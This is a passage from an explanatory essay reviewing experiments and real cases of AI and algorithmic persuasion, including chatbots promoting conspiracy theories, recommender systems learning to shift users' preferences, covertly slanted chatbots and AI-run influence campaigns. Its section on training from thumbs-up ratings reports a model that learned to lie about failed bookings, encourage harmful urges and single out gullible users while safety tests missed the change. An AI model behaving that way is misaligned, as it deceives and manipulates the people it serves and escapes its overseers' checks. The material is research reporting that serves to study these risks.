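Most of the change did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A flu campaign may not need a longer effect, since Maria has to be willing to get vaccinated only once a year. A party that wanted to change someone's general outlook would need to talk to them again.

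The participants were also paid to hold these conversations. Maria might close the chat after one message, or never open it. If 5% of people completed a conversation that shifted their views by 13 points, and the rest didn't change, the average effect would be about 0.7 points.

### Arguing for things that aren't true

AI is about equally good at increasing and reducing belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The figures below are changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

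| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, but a simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

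This instruction would barely weaken the health authority's messages, because the model corrected false beliefs about as well with it as without it. It would weaken messages claiming that the vaccine causes flu much more, but someone who wanted to spread that claim could leave the instruction out. A developer can build a similar limit into the model. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 followed instructions to promote a conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

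The false beliefs were easy to correct straight away. After promoting a theory, the AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, which a real propagandist wouldn't provide. In the GPT-4o experiments without the accuracy instruction, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also more cautious about what they would share publicly than about what they believed privately. Conversations against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while conversations in favour had little effect on what they would share.

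Costello and colleagues used a causal forest to find who was easiest to persuade. Some participants heard arguments for a theory and others heard arguments against it. The gap in belief change between these two groups was 39 points among the most persuadable quarter of participants and 18 points among the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used it often were harder to persuade. Age, race, religiosity and politics were not reliably linked to persuadability, although these are the details a campaign is most likely to have on file.

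## Steering people over time, openly or covertly

The health authority's campaign lasts all autumn, so it can send Maria several messages and use each one to prepare for the next. *Reinforcement learning* is a way for software to learn such sequences by trial and error. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out how it applies to recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on news and social media sites. It has four main parts:

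- The *state* is what the system has recorded about a person so far, such as which posts Maria saw and which she clicked on.
- The *action* is what the system shows her next.
- The *reward* is the number the system tries to maximise, usually a measure of engagement such as clicks or likes.
- The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for every state.

The contextual bandits described earlier also use information about each person, but they pick the message that should work best now. A reinforcement learning system also counts how a message changes the next state:

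value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best plan from the next state

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If it is 0.9, a like tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much as a like today.

Suppose an app shows Maria one post today and one tomorrow, and gets a reward of 1 for each post she likes. She likes 50% of practical posts about flu clinics and 30% of posts that accuse officials of hiding side effects. But seeing one accusing post would make her more suspicious, and she would then like 80% of later ones.

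| Today's post | Tomorrow's post | Expected likes |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Practical | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Practical | Accusing | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Accusing | Practical | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Accusing | Accusing | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A system that maximises only the next like shows her practical posts on both days, but one that maximises likes across both days starts with an accusing post, because the likes it gains tomorrow outweigh those it loses today. This holds whenever γ is above two-thirds. The app can learn this by trying the different orders on enough people and recording which one earns the most likes, without being programmed to make people suspicious or having any concept of suspicion.

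### When changing people's preferences pays

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. They define it as occurring when a system sometimes makes recommendations that it wouldn't have made if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. In that world, the app would show Maria two practical posts, so showing her the accusing ones counts as tampering.

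One experiment used simulated users, who each received 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Every article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The system choosing the articles learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out the user's politics. It then showed the left-wing user mostly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks, before switching to left-wing articles for the second half, when the user was more partisan. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and didn't try this strategy on centrists because it didn't work on them.

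The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the results show what software can learn but not how real people react. A much simpler policy, which picked articles at random for a while and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to tampering even though tampering added little reward. The similar rewards also suggest that a platform could avoid tampering without losing much engagement.

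In another simulation, avoiding steering users' preferences involved a larger trade-off. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) designed simulated users who were easier to satisfy if they had certain preferences. The researchers then scored each system's recommendations against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

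| System | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Maximises all three scores over the long term | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement achieved 31% more of it than the short-term system, but its recommendations were worthless by users' original standards. Training a system on all three scores prevented most of the shift in users' preferences, but produced about 30% less engagement than the long-term system. The short-term system also shifted preferences, though by less, so optimising for short-term engagement doesn't fully solve the problem.

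It is not obvious which preferences a system ought to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises the total score will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that sticks to people's original preferences avoids this, but may lock in bad ones. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when treatment began.

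The researchers compared eight possible rules. Each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. The health authority would face the same problem, because a strict penalty for changing Maria's preferences would stop it from helping her get over her fear of needles.

### Steering a crowd without lying

A planner can also steer people who learn from each other without telling them anything false. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who controls only how clear each person's information is.

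Suppose a company sells a flu remedy, and nobody, including the company, knows whether it works. People decide one after another whether to buy it. Each person sees what earlier people did and reads a personalised review that is right with probability q. Everyone knows q, and the company can't fake reviews, but it can pay to make them clearer or vaguer.

If people start out 60% confident that the remedy works, the company gains from vagueness. When q is 70%, an unfavourable review lowers a reader's confidence to

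(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 39%,

and that person doesn't buy. Only the 54% of people who get favourable reviews do. When q is 55%, an unfavourable review lowers confidence only to 55%, so everyone buys. Their purchases then reveal nothing about their reviews, and the next person also starts at 60%. Economists call this an *information cascade*, because people go on copying each other and stop learning.

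If people start out only 40% confident, the company needs clear reviews. A vague favourable review would raise confidence to just 45%, which is too low for anyone to buy. A clear favourable review raises it to 61%, and 46% of people get one. In the full model, a planner who wants people to make a particular choice also deliberately blurs information at some levels of public confidence, while one who wants people to choose correctly never gains from blurring it.

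Fact-checkers would find nothing false in any of these reviews. Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the planner and the public, and the planner's strategy broadly matched the theory. However, the theory assumes that people update their beliefs perfectly and know exactly how reliable their information is, which real shoppers rarely do.

### Manipulation learned from thumbs-up ratings

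Chatbot companies can train their models on users' ratings, which cost them nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from this. They trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, in four kinds of conversation:

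- When users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, it learned to tell users that it had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

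The model had already been through safety training and had rarely done most of these things before. In these tests every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore ran further tests of the conversations about harmful urges, in which as few as 2% of users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew of their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice.

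An example with invented figures shows why training can lead to this. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of sensible ones, while other users give a thumbs-up to 10% of encouraging replies and 70% of sensible ones. If the model gives everyone sensible advice, it gets a thumbs-up in 69.2% of conversations. If it encourages the gullible users and gives everyone else sensible advice, that rises to 70.4%. The gain is small, but training rewards it. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no gullible users.

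Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data, even up to 75% of it, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Removing harmful conversations worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead.

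None of this required long-term planning, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried sequences of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and the model was not clearly more harmful. The experiments involved no real users, but Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real people about whether their answers were correct. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by choosing replies with a model trained on real people's changes of opinion. Persuasion was the goal in those experiments, so the result doesn't show how often training on ordinary ratings produces manipulation by accident.

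### Experiments on social media feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how real people on X reacted to changes in their feeds, without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved such posts down the feed or added more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

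People then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 2 degrees. The researchers equate the changes to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the changes lasted.

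Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm on 4,965 American users in 2023. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

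| Outcome | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People's party identification and feelings about the two parties did not detectably change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identities.

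Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who already used it, probably because the algorithm promotes conservative posts, and people who start following conservative activists as a result still see their posts in the chronological feed. In reinforcement learning terms, the algorithm had permanently changed the state. This could explain why a large 2020 experiment that switched Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one found no effect on their politics.

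These results don't show that anyone at X set out to make users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. The effects were found among the minority of users who had turned the algorithm off before the experiment, so other people might react differently.

Ranking posts by engagement can have unintended political effects. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than those in a chronological feed. They also made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled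 experiment in which personalisation and rewards for engagement together increased extremism and polarisation.

Other changes to what people see have had less effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, but did not make them less polarised. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments on YouTube in which slanted recommendations also caused little detectable polarisation. The tone of posts may therefore matter more than whether they come from the reader's own side.

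Platforms could use the same methods to reduce hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms in a large field experiment. Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, how often users had positive experiences, and how long they were active on the platform.

All these experiments applied one ranking rule to everyone in a group. None trained a system to move particular people towards a chosen belief, and doing so could have larger effects.

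### Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot

An AI company could try to steer its users by secretly telling its chatbot to favour one side of an issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to find out how well this would work. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks to get used to it. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

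- The covert group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The open-persuasion group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and because it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. These were the effects, in the direction the chatbot argued:

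| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on attitudes runs from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks for change in only one direction. The 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect.

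The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. It came up in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Hearing more of them didn't seem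 to increase the effect. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

Timing may explain some of the rest. People in the open group took the survey right after their conversation, whereas most people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks before. Among people who had a conversation suited to the subject within 24 hours of the survey, the effect of being in the covert group was 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and these people may have differed from the rest, but the result fits other experiments in which the effects of persuasion faded.

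Another test suggests that a hidden slant can work when people do discuss the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot either to be positive or to give a balanced view, then paid participants to talk to it about social media. The positive version improved attitudes to social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. A slant on flu vaccines in October, when people ask about them anyway, might therefore have more effect than a slant on a subject the chatbot has to bring up itself.

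Most political subjects come up even less often than basic income did. On the researchers' service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Anthropic found that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, and that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

Covert persuasion also made people slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, which was larger than the change in their opinion of basic income. But their trust in the chatbot and their use of it during the experiment did not detectably fall.

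The instruction costs almost nothing to add, so even a tiny effect could be valuable to a company with hundreds of millions of users. To achieve the same average effect openly, the company would need about one user in ten to have a persuasive conversation. People who use a chatbot to plan trips and write emails may not agree to that without being paid.

The experiment didn't test several stronger methods. The chatbot followed a fixed, restrained instruction and had no training in persuasion. It didn't learn from each reply which argument to try next, so the experiment didn't test a reinforcement learning policy. The researchers also didn't try slanting many subjects at once or giving the chatbot biased sources. Real users may know and trust their chatbot for years. But people might resist more on an issue they care about, and ordinary users aren't paid to have ten conversations a week. Participants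 also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive messages, which could have made them more careful.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A wearable device could give a chatbot information that the wearer never chose to share. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the model received the measurements and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

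While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it received the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when sensing was on (margin of error about 0.5). People moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

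After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance. They always learned about it halfway through, so the change might be due to tiredness or boredom rather than the disclosure. Their opinions showed no clear sign that the disclosure protected them.

The experiment can't establish that measuring people's bodily responses made the chatbot more persuasive. With sensing off, the model received neither the measurements nor the instruction to adapt its tone. It also asked questions in only 68% of its replies with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off, so people may have been responding to a more assertive style. Wei and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the model the same instruction with another person's heart rate.

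## What happened when such methods were used on whole populations

Several organisations have tried large parts of the loop on real populations, but hardly any have published measurements of the effect. The most famous organisation to have tried it is the British firm Cambridge Analytica.

### Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist at the University of Cambridge, made a Facebook app that asked people questions about their personality. About 270,000 people downloaded it. Facebook also let the app collect data on its users' friends, so it may have gathered information from up to 87 million profiles. Cambridge Analytica used these data to predict people's personalities. The firm worked for two Republican candidates in the 2016 presidential race, first Ted Cruz, whose campaign paid it $5.8 million, and then Donald Trump.

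Cambridge Analytica advertised that it held more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults. The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, whose office examined the firm's computers and emails, told Parliament in October 2020 that this may have been an exaggeration. Her office found that the firm combined data from several commercial sources and analysed them with widely available methods. Its models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the staff doubted the predictions and worried that the firm was promising clients more than it could deliver. Denham also found that the firm had not worked on the Brexit referendum "beyond some initial enquiries".

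Cambridge Analytica collected data, inferred personality and helped to deliver messages. It never published a randomised experiment comparing voters who saw its adverts with similar voters who didn't, so the adverts' effect has not been measured. Some of the targeting in Trump's campaign was much simpler than the firm's reputation suggests, and required only a rough guess at each person's politics rather than their personality. Supporters saw triumphant pictures of Trump and directions to polling stations, while swing voters saw adverts featuring his better-known supporters or attacking Hillary Clinton.

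Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, which gave him the presidency. An effect too small for most experiments to detect could have decided the election, but so could many other factors.

### GoLaxy's leaked papers

GoLaxy is a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of its leaked internal documents. They said GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The documents also describe an automated propaganda system that collects social media posts, works out what people care about, writes messages to suit them, posts these from realistic fake accounts and adapts to the response. GoLaxy denied running a network of bots or profiling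 people psychologically.

GoLaxy's documents describe nearly the whole loop. They suggest that the company had used its methods in Hong Kong and in Taiwan before the 2024 presidential election, but Goldstein and Benson did not report a measured effect on opinion in either place. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least, won in Taiwan. He might have won by more without interference, so his victory doesn't prove that GoLaxy's methods failed. A company's internal papers may also describe what it hopes to sell rather than what it has built, as the investigation of Cambridge Analytica showed.

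### Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on propagandists it has caught using ChatGPT. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that provokes violence or a change in policy). Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

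The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covers accounts that OpenAI announced it had banned on 8 October 2026. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

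In these operations, AI mostly helped with writing and delivering messages. Accounts of them contain little sign that the operators predicted uplift, ran randomised tests or allocated a budget. The Breakout Scale measures how far a message travels, not how many minds it changes. Officials may have to deny a story that convinced nobody, or one that convinced people who never see the denial.

The reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught. An operator who avoids detection, or who runs a downloadable model on private computers, won't appear in them. Clumsy operations are probably easier to catch, so the failures in the reports may not be typical.

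### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI to text with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the software bases its replies on material the campaign has approved, records what voters care about and is sometimes used to try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used it, told the reporter he was "personally pretty against AI".

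The best-documented case came a few months earlier, in the April election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired a company called Convos to text voters identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won by a wide margin, but the group reported no comparison with voters it hadn't texted.

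Other reported reply rates vary. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said that the company had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 messages. Both statements could be true if each person received several messages, or if a brief reply such as "stop" doesn't count as a conversation. Tadepalli cites a campaign that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

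These campaigns completed more of the loop than the foreign propagandists did. They started with a voter list and a guess at who was undecided, and the conversations gave them new data. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. The campaigns seem to have lacked a randomised experiment, without which they couldn't tell whether the undecided voters were also the persuadable ones.

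Defend Our Courts would have learned little from an ordinary experiment. If the conversations raised support for Taylor by 10 percentage points among the 10,000 people who replied and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect across the 1.1 million would be 0.09 points. If the group had texted only a random half of them, the difference between the halves would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 points, more than twice the effect, even if the group had known how everybody voted.

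It could have measured the effect by sending everyone the same opening text and then randomly splitting the people who replied into two groups. Half would have had a conversation about Taylor, and the other half a neutral one about where and when to vote. If all 10,000 then answered a survey, the margin of error would be about 2 points, small enough to detect a 10-point effect easily.

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated adverts than on texting. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) reports an estimate that spending on these adverts had passed $137 million by late October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections. The total later reached at least $187 million, about 90% of it from Republicans, according to Tadepalli. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas and a frequent target of such adverts, won his race. *AI-generated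 political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

These adverts are weak evidence about personalised persuasion, because a campaign can make a video with AI and show it to everybody in Texas without any targeting or tailoring. Campaigns may also keep quiet about their more interesting uses of AI. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data while relying heavily on digital advertising, and suggests that the most effective uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later.

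### Field experiments with millions of people

Researchers have measured how some simpler campaigns affected very large numbers of people. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond and colleagues tested a message that Facebook showed American adults on the day of the 2010 midterms. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote, a button to report that they had voted, and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

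The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records. People who saw a reminder with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder, while the reminder without faces made no difference. The margin of error was roughly 0.3 points despite the size of the experiment, because only about 1% of the users were in the group that saw no reminder.

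Friends of people who saw the message, especially close friends, were also more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14% of the voting-age population. Facebook used one message on one day and made no predictions about individual users. But the message only encouraged people to vote, so it could not help a particular candidate unless Facebook showed it mainly to that candidate's supporters.

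Changing how people vote is much harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on contact such as canvassing, phone calls and post, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of such contact on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero.

The researchers found two exceptions. Campaign contact could persuade voters when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters. Contact months before the election could also have an effect when measured immediately, but that effect faded. Obama's 2012 phone experiment falls under the second exception.

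Digital advertising has had similarly small effects. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested an $8.9 million social media programme against Trump that ran for eight months in five battleground states in 2020. It targeted 2 million people whom the campaign considered persuadable and who followed politics little. The researchers withheld the ads from a randomly chosen share of them.

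The adverts had no detectable effect on turnout overall. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a model classed as leaning towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two groups about 4% of the time. If each group had a million members, and everyone who voted chose the candidate the model predicted, the programme would have gained Biden 4,000 votes and lost Trump 3,000. Biden's margin would have improved by 7,000 votes, at a cost of nearly $1,300 per vote. The experiment relied on voting records, so it couldn't measure whether anyone changed sides.

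In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates, donations or turnout.

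That result suggests that the adverts people were seeing, taken together, made little difference in those six weeks. It doesn't show that online adverts can't persuade, because the campaigns aimed most of their presidential adverts at their own supporters, and fundraising appeals were the most common kind. The experiment also removed both parties' adverts at once, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

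None of these experiments used the complete loop, in which a system keeps testing messages and choosing people by uplift. Such a system might do better than the campaigns studied, but those campaigns had effects of well under one percentage point.

### Scaling up the laboratory results

In experiments, a conversation with an AI moves people's opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. To estimate what the same conversation would do to a population, we can multiply four quantities:

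population effect = share reached × share who respond × effect on those who respond × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 people just before an election and 1.7% reply. If those 17,000 people move an average of 10 points, the average opinion of all 1,000,000 moves 0.17 points. If the campaign sends the texts several months earlier, most of that shift disappears by election day. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months.

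The formula can also be applied to people who ask a chatbot about an election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had done this for the 2026 elections.

| Campaign | Reached | Respond | Effect | Lasts | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts just before the vote | 100% | 1.7% | 10 points | 100% | 0.17 points |
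| The same texts months earlier | 100% | 1.7% | 10 points | 15% | 0.03 points |
| Every chatbot slants its answers the same way | 8% | 100% | 10 points | 100% | 0.8 points |

The last row is close to a worst case because it assumes that all the AI companies favour the same side and that a slanted answer works as well as a full persuasive conversation. The eight-week experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot gives reason to doubt the second assumption. Bode and Groome also report that most people with political questions want facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer ask whom to vote for.

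Even the first row may overestimate the effect. If only 15% of the people who reply have a proper conversation and the rest don't change their minds, the effect falls from 0.17 points to about 0.03. People who reply to political texts may also be unusual, since some will already be supporters and others will be replying to complain.

Sceptics mainly question how many people would respond. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the easy part, while getting somebody's attention is difficult and shifting a settled view is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments trust the AI by default, have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

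Recruitment for the experiments supports this. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, offering money to take part in an eight-week study, and 4,423 enrolled, or fewer than one in 1,100. Joining a study for several weeks is a bigger commitment than answering a text, but the figure shows how unusual the people in such experiments are.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and notes that the canvassers who lost to AI at fundraising were competing for donations of less than a pound.

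But Linch also describes a case where AI seems to have done better on a real forum than in a test. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that its models wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers from Zurich then secretly ran AI accounts on the forum, which ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. The accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

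The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them may not mean much. People on the forum have also asked for counterarguments, so getting their attention is not a problem. The case suggests that the laboratory effects are real but depend on finding people willing to listen.

### Why small effects might still matter

Researchers who are more worried point out that a small effect can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a close election can go to whichever campaign shifts opinion more. In their experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders.

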